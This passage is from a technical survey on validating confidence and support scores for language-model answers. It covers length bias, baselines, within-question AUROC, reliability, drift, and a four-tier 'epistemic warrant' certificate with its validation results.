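Santilli and colleagues found this effect in practice. They tested eight scoring methods, plus answer length as a baseline, on four question sets and four models with about 7 billion parameters, and marked the answers in seven ways. Length was competitive when word overlap or embeddings were used to mark the answers, but ranked last when a model judge was used. Several scores based on token probabilities also depend on length, because multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller product.

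Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much an author could improve a method's ranking by choosing the marker. When the reference was the average of several judges, answer length ranked in the top three of 14 methods in 31% of comparisons. With the marker that most favoured length, that share rose to 56%. For a score based on the least probable token, the share rose from 13% to 50%.

Both groups recommend model judges over word overlap, but judges may share other biases with a score. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary and writing style could affect both a judge's verdict and a model's stated confidence. They also warn against using the same model in the scoring method and as the judge, because its mistakes could then make the score look better than it is.

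Length can also distort the score itself, even if the labels are perfect. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, tested six uncertainty scores on eight translation sets, a summarisation set and a set of school mathematics problems. The answers came from three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Their correction fits a straight line to the scores and subtracts the value expected at each length:

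corrected uncertainty = uncertainty − uncertainty expected at that length

If a translation has an uncertainty of 0.60 and the line gives 0.50 for its length, the corrected value is 0.10.

But length sometimes predicts quality. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell as solutions got longer, while longer summaries were slightly better. For these tasks, Vashurin and colleagues also subtract the quality expected at that length, which restores the part of the length trend that reflects quality. They treat translation quality as independent of length, although more than half of the 72 trends they list for it are statistically significant, and most of those are small.

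They measured the benefit with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. On translation, when the score was the probability of the whole answer, the correction raised the ratio by 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the quality measure. Word overlap among repeated answers was the only one of the six scores that an outsider could calculate. It had the weakest link with length, and the correction changed its ratio by at most 0.03. Outsiders may therefore gain little from correcting agreement scores for length, but they still need to mark long answers fairly.

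### Questions, topics and models kept for the test

An evaluator should set some questions aside before choosing weights, prompts, a recalibration curve or a threshold, and should keep all answers to a question on the same side of the split. The first test can use a random split of the questions, but this usually leaves the same subjects and models on both sides, so it can't show how well the score will work on new ones. Testing that requires leaving out a whole subject, and then a whole model, while fitting the score.

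The test set needs enough correct and incorrect answers. In one experiment in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), the AUROC had a standard deviation of about five percentage points over five runs because the test set contained only about 280 correct answers.

Repeatedly checking results on the test set also turns it into fitting data. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) avoided this by fixing the features, model type and success criterion in advance, then using the test questions once. Bulut was testing whether signals from the first 512 tokens of a model's reasoning predict success better than facts known beforehand.

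### Baselines that never read the answer

Bulut's baseline used the problem's difficulty rating and topic, five simple counts from its text, and the name of the model. It had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding the early signals raised this to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so the study found no clear benefit but can't rule out a moderate one.

A score can predict correctness well just by tracking which questions are hard. Bulut estimated each problem's difficulty without reading the answer being scored, and this estimate alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1. Agreement scores may also benefit from tracking difficulty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports that semantic entropy, instability under changed prompts and solution length all rise with the share of models that get a problem wrong.

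If a test includes several models, knowing which model is answering also helps predict whether it will succeed. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tested a predictor that gives every task the same difficulty, so its predictions depend only on the ability of the system attempting the task, and the AUROC was still 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.806, although such a predictor can't tell two tasks in the same benchmark apart.

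A classifier that uses only surface features of the text is another useful baseline. *PARALLAX* (2026) rechecks every AUROC above 0.85 in its main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B. It compares each detector with a simple classifier that uses only an embedding of the text. It also calculates a confidence interval and repeats the test with shuffled labels, which should give an AUROC of about 0.5. Only three results passed. The detectors use the model's activations, but a score built from outside signals could depend on the same surface features.

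A table should compare the support score with at least four simple predictors: the model's average accuracy, the benchmark's average accuracy, a predictor that uses only the question, and answer length. The most important result is how much adding the score to these predictors improves the prediction.

### Comparing answers to the same question

A question's difficulty can't help tell apart two answers that the same model gives to it. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. The model gets the first question right nine times and the second once. All ten answers to the first question score 1, and all ten answers to the second score 0.

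| Pairs of one right and one wrong answer | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer the same question | 18 | 0.50 |
| They answer different questions | 82 | 0.99 |
| All pairs | 100 | 0.90 |

Bulut writes the overall result as a weighted average, where λ is the share of pairs that belong to the same question:

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

With 500 questions and the same number of answers to each, λ, the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs that come from the same question, is at most 1/500. With one answer per question, it is 0. The usual AUROC therefore compares almost entirely answers to different questions. Bulut reconstructed a published classifier that reads activations after only four tokens, and its AUROC was 0.849 overall but 0.496 among answers to the same problem.

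The same problem arises when an evaluator mixes easy and hard question sets. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that one method can even have a higher overall AUROC than another that beats it within each set.

Zhou and colleagues tested four scores based on token probabilities, using five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. For every model, each score was better at comparing answers to different questions than answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance when comparing answers to the same question. Pinocchio, a text-only method, did better than chance in a similar test by its developers.

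Which comparison matters depends on what the score is for. An estimate of difficulty can help an editor decide which answers to check first. But a program that has to choose between "Born" and "Sommerfeld" needs a score that can distinguish between answers to the same question, as *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) also notes. Anyone who claims that a score measures the support for a particular answer needs such a score too. Semantic entropy gives all answers to a question the same score, so it always gets exactly 0.5 on the within-question comparison.

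Agents work through a task in many steps, so *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compares attempts at the same task at the same step. Otherwise, a score could do well just by tracking how many steps an attempt has taken.

### Resampling whole questions

Ten answers to one question are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a test has 100 questions with ten answers each, and whether one answer is right has a correlation of 0.5 with whether another answer to the same question is. For estimating average accuracy, the number of independent answers to which the 1,000 answers are equivalent is:

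1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 182

An interval that treats all 1,000 as independent would be less than half as wide as it should be. Althoubi and Bulut avoid this with a bootstrap over whole questions:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Include all the answers to each question drawn, as many times as the question appears.
3. Calculate the AUROC.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

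To compare two scores, the evaluator calculates both on each resample and records the difference. Using the same mix of easy and hard questions for both scores usually makes the interval for the difference narrower. The interval doesn't cover variation from choosing another judge, another model or a new subject.

### Risk and coverage

AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, but many users act only on the answers with the highest scores. Coverage is the share of answers they accept, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose two scores rank the same ten answers, six of them right, from highest to lowest:

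- Score A: wrong, right, right, right, right, right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong
- Score B: right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong

In both rankings, the right answer comes first in 18 of the 24 pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75.

| Coverage | Risk with score A | Risk with score B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 14% | 29% |
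| 100% | 40% | 40% |

Score B is better for a user who accepts only three answers, while score A is better for one who accepts seven. Score A behaves like an agreement score on a set with one self-consistent error, which it ranks first.

The prediction-rejection ratio reduces such a table to one number:

ratio = (average accuracy of accepted answers − result of a random ranking) ÷ (result of a perfect ranking − result of a random ranking)

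Averaged over the ten possible levels of coverage, accuracy is 0.64 for A, 0.78 for B, 0.89 for a perfect ranking and 0.60 for a random one. The ratios are 0.15 for A and 0.63 for B, a large gap given that both scores have the same AUROC. But A is better at 70% coverage, which the ratio doesn't show, so a user who knows the intended coverage should look at the risk at that level.

Some decisions depend on the size of the scores as well as their ranking. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one of five answers is right and scores twice as high as each of the other four, which are identical and wrong. The wrong answer still wins a vote weighted by score, 4 to 2. Althoubi therefore recommends testing confidence signals on the decisions people will make with them.

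### When the share of right answers changes

A score can keep its AUROC on harder questions and still become badly calibrated. This follows from Menon and colleagues' definitions, because AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed among right answers and among wrong ones, while the probability that an answer with a given score is right also depends on how common right answers are.

Suppose 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers get a high score, and the rest get a low one. An evaluator calibrates the score on questions that the model gets right 75% of the time, and a user then applies it to questions that the model gets right only 25% of the time:

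| Model's accuracy | Right when the score is high | Right when the score is low | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 60% | 0.70 |
| 25% | 50% | 14% | 0.70 |

On the new questions, the user still sees "90%" beside answers that are right only half the time. If a right answer gains the user one point and a wrong one loses four, an answer is worth accepting only when its chance of being right is above 80%. Accepting the high-scoring answers would gain an average of 0.5 points each on the old questions and lose an average of 1.5 points each on the new ones.

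If the user can estimate the model's accuracy on the new questions, for example by marking a random sample, Bayes' rule corrects the probabilities:

new odds = old odds × (new accuracy as odds ÷ old accuracy as odds)

For the high score, this gives 9 × (1/3 ÷ 3) = 1, or a 50% chance of being right.

The correction assumes that right answers get high scores as often as before, and that wrong answers do too. Harder questions can break this assumption, for example if the model repeats its wrong answers more often, so that more of them get a high score. If 40% of the wrong answers on the new questions got a high score instead of 20%, only a third of the high-scoring answers would be right. The user would then have to mark enough new answers at each level of the score to refit the calibration.

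## Does the score repeat itself?

A test on hundreds of graded answers shows how well a score works on average. But a user usually gets one score for one answer, and measuring the same answer again might give a different score.

### Error or real change

Suppose the score for "Max Born" falls from 0.8 on Monday to 0.6 on Friday. There are several possible causes:

| What differs | Measurement error | Real change |
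|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | The model happened to name Born less often | None |
| Wording of the prompt | Two wordings with the same meaning give different scores | The new wording asks something else |
| Judge or entailment model | The new judge is stricter | None |
| Retrieved sources | The search missed a page it found before | Someone published new evidence |
| Date | A website was offline on Friday | The right answer changed, as it can for "Who is the prime minister?" |
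| Model version | The new version writes longer answers, which the classifier groups badly | The new version favours Born less strongly |

How to interpret the last row also depends on what the score is meant to measure. If a new version of the model names Born less often, the drop in the score reflects a real change in the model's preference. But if the score is meant to measure support for "Max Born", the drop is an error, because the university record supports that answer as well as it did before.

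### Sampling error in the agreement share

If a model gives an answer with probability p, the share of K independent repetitions that match it has this standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ K)

At p = 0.8, the standard error is 0.18 for five repetitions and 0.06 for fifty. Suppose a user accepts an answer when its share is at least 0.75. An answer with p = 0.8 should pass and one with p = 0.7 should fail, but chance often decides:

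| Repetitions | Standard error at p = 0.8 | Passes if p = 0.8 | Passes if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 74% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 68% | 38% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 81% | 22% |

Two separate sets of five repetitions would give opposite verdicts on the better answer 39% of the time. Putting a share of 0.8 two standard errors above the threshold of 0.75 would take 256 repetitions. With five or ten repetitions, the threshold is effectively 0.8, because that is the lowest share that passes.

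The formula is misleading when all the answers match. Five matches out of five give an estimated standard error of 0, but an answer that the model gives only 55% of the time would still produce five matches in 5% of attempts.

Small samples also make a model look more consistent than it is. If a model names Born and Sommerfeld equally often, the larger share among five answers averages 0.69 instead of 0.5, because the user counts whichever name happens to lead. Semantic entropy errs in the same direction, since a small sample misses rare answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, estimate the number of meanings with a formula that ecologists use for unseen species:

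estimated meanings = meanings seen × answers ÷ (answers − meanings seen only once)

If ten answers name Born six times, Sommerfeld three times and Franck once, the estimate is 3 × 10 ÷ 9 = 3.3. McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with Lin and colleagues' graph measure and used the result to correct the entropy. They tested the correction on five open-weight models with about 4 to 12 billion parameters, comparing entropies from ten answers with a reference value computed from 100 answers. On biomedical questions, which can have many right answers, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8.

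Setting the temperature to 0, where a provider allows it, mostly hides the variation. The model then picks the most probable token even when its probabilities are spread widely across tokens (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*).

### Changes in wording

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two.

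If the formats measured the same confidence, they should rank the questions similarly. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing. The numbers varied too little to correlate much with anything, because 87% of them were 90 or higher. But the models also passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90, even though answering with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points on average.

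Newer models' scores changed less when the rewording was milder. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept 99 trivia answers fixed and asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 how likely each answer was to be correct. They then paraphrased the request, or asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 1. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8. Some of the changes in Sonnet's scores may be ordinary variation between runs, because its interface did not allow a temperature of 0 and the comparison did not include a repeat of the original wording.

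### Repeat correlation and the sources of variance

The usual measure of reliability is a repeat correlation: score the same set of answers twice and correlate the two sets of scores. If each score is a true value plus independent random error, the correlation estimates this share:

reliability = variance of true values ÷ total variance of scores

The correlation between repeated measurements reflects only the errors that differ between them. If both measurements use the same prompt and judge, any answer the judge misreads gets the wrong score both times. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, therefore varies conditions such as the prompt and the judge separately and estimates how much variance each causes.

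The variances in this example are invented. The last two columns both use ten measurements per answer:

| Source of variance | One measurement | Ten runs, one wording, one judge | One run for each of five wordings and two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between answers | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Wording affects some answers more than others | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0016 |
| Judge favours some answers over others | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
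| Random sampling | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Reliability | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Averaging divides each error by the number of wordings, judges or runs it varies with. Ten runs with one wording and one judge reduce only the sampling error. If the user repeated all ten runs, the two sets of averages would correlate at 0.060 ÷ 0.062 = 0.97, even though the reliability across wordings and judges is only 0.65.

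*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same pattern with simulated ratings of language learners' writing. Repeated runs with one prompt and one model had a reliability of about 0.93, but the reliability of a single rating fell to 0.74 when differences between prompts and models counted as error. Averaging five runs raised it only to 0.78, while averaging four ratings from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

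The table leaves out errors that shift every score equally. A judge that takes 0.1 off every answer's score doesn't change the ranking, but it can push answers below a fixed threshold. In Kishore's simulation, counting such shifts lowered the reliability of a single rating from 0.74 to 0.67.

In real data, the largest source of error depends on the task. Three model judges rated the safety of answers from four models, and Messing split the variance of the average rating by source. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 44% of it, disagreements about particular answers for another 17%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. On multiple-choice questions with an answer key, which needed no judge, about 80% of the variance came from the choice of questions and 3% from the wording. These shares apply to averages over a benchmark, so they may differ for the score of a single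 answer. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding questions does not reduce the error from the choice of judge.

Judges can also grade the same text differently from one run to the next. In the study by Zhao and Li, GPT's grades for a single run had a reliability of 0.94, but only 36% of its grades were identical between runs. The average difference was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 4. That is small enough to preserve most of the ranking, but it could still move answers near a pass mark to the other side of it.

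A reliability figure also applies only to the model and questions it was measured on. Over ten runs of a simulated survey, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one question and 0.77 on another, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Reliability depends on the spread of the answers too. In the invented example, reducing the variance between answers from 0.040 to 0.020 would lower the reliability of the ten runs from 0.65 to 0.48, even with the same errors.

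### How unreliability limits correlations

Random error weakens a score's correlation with anything else. If the errors in two measures are independent, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Suppose experts rate how well the sources support each answer, and their ratings have a reliability of 0.70. If a score has a reliability of 0.65, its expected correlation with the ratings is at most √(0.65 × 0.70) = 0.67, even if both measure the same property. An observed correlation of 0.50 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.50 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.74. Using the repeat correlation of 0.97 by mistake would raise the limit to 0.82 and make the score look worse than it is.

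The correction accounts for random error but not for bias. In Kishore's simulation, the averaged model ratings had a reliability of 0.93 and the averaged human ratings 0.87, which limited the correlation between them to 0.90. The observed correlation was 0.88, nearly perfect after correction. But Kishore had built a preference for long texts into the model ratings, which added 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. That preference repeated in every run, so it counted as a true difference between texts and increased the apparent reliability.

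### A constant score is perfectly repeatable

A program that gives every answer 0.5 has no measurement error, but its score says nothing about any answer. A score therefore has to stay the same when nothing relevant changes, and to change when the answer does. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measure this in three ways:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores when the prompt changes but the answer keeps its meaning.
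- Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation among answers to one prompt that have the same meaning.
- Sensitivity is how much more the scores differ between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

Suppose a model answers "Max Born" twice and "Arnold Sommerfeld" once. If both "Max Born" answers score 0.8 and the "Arnold Sommerfeld" answer scores 0.3, stability is 1 and sensitivity is 0.5. If all three answers score 0.7, stability is still 1 but sensitivity is 0.

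None of the three measures needs an answer key. The researchers first tried stability and sensitivity on simulated scores for 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each:

| Simulated score | AUROC | Calibration error | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Chance of a right answer to that question | 0.83 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
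| Random 0 or 1, based on that chance | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The third score doesn't depend on the answer, yet it has a good AUROC, almost perfect calibration and perfect stability. Sensitivity is the only measure that exposes this problem, but it isn't enough by itself because the random score also differs between answers.

Xia and colleagues then tested ten methods on 11 models, including GPT-4o, and four sets of short factual questions. They used ten wordings of the instruction to answer, and ten sampled answers per question. An outsider could use only two of the methods, stated confidence and a trained external predictor. These are the ranges of the averages for the four sets:

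| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |
| External predictor that reads question and answer | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Token probability that the model's answer is true | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Classifier that reads activations at the end of the question | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The high robustness and stability figures are less impressive than they look. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so both measures run from 0.5 to 1. A model that states about 95% confidence in every answer will do well on both. This explains how stated confidence can be robust here even though Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation between formats. Scores that barely vary have a small standard deviation, but their order can still be close to random.

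The robustness test also changed only the instruction to answer. When Xia and colleagues instead changed the request for confidence, for example by asking for a verbal label rather than a number, the average standard deviation rose from 0.014 to 0.087, so robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913.

Low sensitivity can be appropriate. "Sommerfeld" and "Franck" are both wrong, so they may deserve equally low scores. Sensitivity also doesn't depend on which answer scores higher, so a score that ranks Sommerfeld above Born can be as sensitive as one that does the reverse. The researchers therefore separated out the pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. Sensitivity for these pairs was 0.089 with stated confidence, hardly more than the 0.084 for pairs that were both right or both wrong. With the token probability, it was 0.347 compared with 0.231. On these questions, stated confidence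 would be a poor way to choose between two answers from the same model.

The study left out agreement scores because its measures also rely on repeated answers. Semantic entropy would have a sensitivity of 0 because it gives each question a single score.

### When the model changes

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can update a model's weights, safety rules or servers without changing the name callers use. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) could reach the two newest of their six models only under undated names, so they can't be sure that two rounds of tests a week apart used the same versions of those two.

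A dated model name may not guarantee an unchanged model either. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong effect in eight runs on a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June. The researchers consider an unannounced update the only plausible explanation, but they have no confirmation from OpenAI and report only this one case.

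Finding drift requires knowing how much the results vary without it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. An earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Kaplan cites, reports rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for how often the same version disagreed with itself when asked again. Someone who relies on a support score can adapt the idea:

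1. Choose a fixed set of questions and save the answers, retrieved pages and scores.
2. Run the whole procedure twice on the same day and count how many decisions to accept or reject an answer differ.
3. Run it again a month later and count the differences from the first run.
4. Score the saved answers again with the current judge.

If 12% of decisions differ on the same day and 13% after a month, there is little sign of drift. If 30% differ after a month, something has probably changed. Step 4 helps find the cause. If the saved answers now get clearly different scores, the judge has changed. Otherwise, the cause is more likely the model or the search results.

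The noise in a before-and-after comparison can come from different sources than the noise in a single score. In Kaplan's tests of two small open models, most of the noise came from variation in the models themselves, whereas in Messing's safety ratings most of it came from the judges. One likely reason is that Kaplan used the same judge before and after each change. A judge that is too strict lowers both scores by a similar amount, so much of its bias cancels out in the difference. But the bias remains in each score and can still affect which answers pass a fixed threshold.

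## Testing validity when there is no right answer to check

A score can be almost perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. An answer key helps an evaluator detect this, but many of the questions people ask language models have no key. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) gives the example of a parent who needs a car with six seats for at most $20,000, will accept an SUV or a minivan, and would like low running costs. A five-seat car is a clear error, but several minivans may be equally good answers.

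An evaluator can still check whether an answer meets the firm requirements in a request. Hallak and colleagues examined 3,129 car recommendations that seven language models gave for requests specifying a drivetrain or transmission. They confirmed that 356 recommendations met the requirement and 34 broke it. They could not tell for the other 2,739, for example because the vehicle or configuration was unclear.

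Other people's advice is a poor substitute for an answer key. The models' picks matched a car named in online replies to the same request 21% to 25% of the time. When six models compared their own pick with a car from the replies, without knowing where either came from, they consistently preferred the car from the replies in 2% to 7% of cases. Neither result shows whose advice was better, because the replies may contain bad advice and a model may repeat the preference behind its first pick.

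### Types of validity evidence

Psychologists have the same problem with tests of anxiety or intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to validate a test when no available criterion is fully adequate. The investigator states how the construct should relate to things that people can observe, and then checks those predictions. These are the main types of evidence, applied to a support score:

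| Evidence | What the evaluator checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the test covers the construct | A citation score that checks only whether links work is missing a part: whether the pages support the claims |
| Known groups | Whether groups that should differ do differ | Answers should score lower after someone removes the key document from the sources |
| Convergent | Whether different measures of one property agree | The score should rise with experts' ratings of the evidence |
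| Discriminant | Whether the score differs from measures of other properties | The score should follow the experts' ratings more closely than it follows fluency |
| Outside variables | Whether the score predicts other things as expected | Publishers should later correct fewer of the high-scoring answers |

Known groups should differ on average, but they can overlap. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, churchgoers should score higher than other people on a test of attitude toward the church, but perfect separation would be suspect because some churchgoers dislike the church. Similarly, an answer may still be well supported without the key document if another source confirms it.

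Convergent evidence is stronger when the measures work in different ways. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. Two entailment classifiers that read the same five replies are close to the reliability end. Measures that share a method can also correlate because of the method. Suppose a model judge and a group of experts each rate the support and the fluency of 200 answers:

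| Compared with the judge's support ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Experts' support ratings | 0.50 |
| Experts' fluency ratings | 0.45 |
| The judge's own fluency ratings | 0.75 |

The correlation of 0.50 is less encouraging when compared with the others, which suggest that the judge's support ratings may mostly reflect a general impression of good writing. Campbell and Fiske describe a real case from the 1930s in which three parts of a test of social intelligence correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with parts of a general intelligence test that used the same kinds of task. The results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

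Stated confidence has failed some convergent tests. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, it had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with signals from repeated answers and from activations, although those two signals agreed moderately with each other in most cases. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compares two ways for a model to express confidence: a number from 0 to 100, and a choice to keep or withdraw an answer. Across 20 models, how well a model's choices separated right answers from wrong ones did not predict how well its numbers did (a rank correlation of 0.00). The two tests used different questions, so the difference in format may not be the only cause. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two measures disagree, the problem may be in either measure or in the concept they are meant to measure.

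### Epistemic warrant

In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) apply this approach to single recommendations. Their construct, epistemic warrant, is the range of circumstances in which a recommendation has support.

The term "warrant" comes from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who used it for a property that beliefs have in degrees. A true belief with enough warrant is knowledge. Vardi and Sedoc also treat warrant as a matter of degree and as distinct from truth, but they apply the term to a recommendation in a particular context. They leave out his account of knowledge because a recommendation may have no correct answer to match.

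The idea of a range of circumstances comes from philosophy. Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson, for example, call a belief safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it stays true in similar circumstances. Keith DeRose makes this a matter of degree. The believer's position is stronger the further circumstances can change while the belief still matches the truth.

One of Vardi and Sedoc's examples is whether a laptop or a tablet is preferable for college students. Engineering students are a narrower context, students in general are a wider one, and high-school students are a related one. The four categories of warrant depend on where a recommendation has support:

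| Category | Stated context | Every reasonable narrower context | Every reasonable wider or related context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Warrant | No | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Conditional Warrant | Yes | No | Irrelevant |
| Basic Warrant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong Warrant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "support" and "reasonable" undefined. They require only that people judge whether a context is reasonable without looking at whether the recommendation still holds in it.

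### One recommendation through the four tiers

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it from a model's behaviour, using what they call a reliance certificate. It has four tiers of tests. Suppose a model recommends a laptop for college students. The replies in this example are invented, but the numbers of questions are close to those in the study:

| Tier | Questions | Replies that reverse the recommendation |
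|---|---|---|
| 0: repetition | The same question ten times | 0 of 10 |
| 1: equivalent wording | Options swapped; "preferable" changed to "worse"; both changes together; a close synonym for "college" | 0 of 4 |
| 2: narrower contexts | Engineering students, law students, art students and five others | 1 of 8 (a tablet for art students) |
| 3: wider or related contexts | Students, high-school students, adults and five others | 2 of 8 |

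When the question asks which device is worse, the reply "tablet" agrees with the original recommendation.

The lowest tier with a reversal determines the category. A reversal in tier 0 or 1 means No Warrant, one in tier 2 means Conditional Warrant, and one in tier 3 means Basic Warrant. A recommendation with no reversals gets Strong Warrant. The laptop gets Conditional Warrant because the recommendation reversed for art students, which is a tier 2 reversal. If the model had recommended the tablet even once in the ten repetitions, the laptop would have got No Warrant, regardless of the other results.

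A reversal may be correct. A tablet may be better for art students, and a user buying for a law student can ignore that result. Variation in tier 0 may also correctly reflect that two options are about equally good. The certificate therefore keeps changes in wording separate from changes in context, whereas a perturbation score such as SPUQ averages the effects of its changes into one number.

### How the certificate did in validation

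Vardi and Sedoc used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the altered questions. To check them, 18 people judged how a sample of 24, eight from each of tiers 1 to 3, related to the original questions. For 23 of the 24 questions, most people chose the intended relation. Individual judgements matched the intended relation 98% of the time for narrower contexts, 79% for equivalent wordings, and 72% for wider or related contexts. People judged only how broad each context was, so a narrower context could pass this check even if it was too unusual to be reasonable.

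The known-groups test used 40 questions in ten sets of four, with one question for each category. Experts wrote five of the sets and checked the other five. These are the average categories for each group, where No Warrant counts as 0 and Strong Warrant as 3:

| Model | No Warrant group | Conditional group | Basic group | Strong group | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 30% |
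| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 60% |

The upward trend was statistically significant for every model except GPT-4.1 nano, which was rated No Warrant on 36 of the 40 questions. Rating every question No Warrant would match the experts 25% of the time, so 30% agreement is only slightly better.

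The experts also named the better option for the 30 questions in the three higher groups. Every model recommendation on these questions that was rated above No Warrant matched the experts' choice. How strongly this supports the certificate depends on how often the recommendations rated No Warrant also matched.

For the test against an outside variable, Vardi and Sedoc chose agreement among people. People may picture different cases when they read the same question, such as an engineering student or their own child at high school. If an option is better in all of these cases, people should agree more. The researchers wrote 100 two-option questions on 22 topics and got 20 to 22 people to answer each one:

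human consensus = |votes for one option − votes for the other| ÷ all votes

A split of 14 to 8 gives a consensus of (14 − 8) ÷ 22 = 0.27. The next table shows how many of the 100 recommendations were in the lowest and highest categories, and the rank correlations with human consensus. The correlations for stated confidence are the square roots of the share of variation in consensus that stated confidence explained by itself.

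| Model | No Warrant | Strong Warrant | Correlation of category with consensus | Correlation of stated confidence with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 15 | 0.145 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 9 | 0.369 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 | 27 | 0.520 | 0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 26 | 0.557 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 32 | 0.585 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 31 | 0.497 | 0.56 |
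| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 36 | 0.411 | 0.45 |

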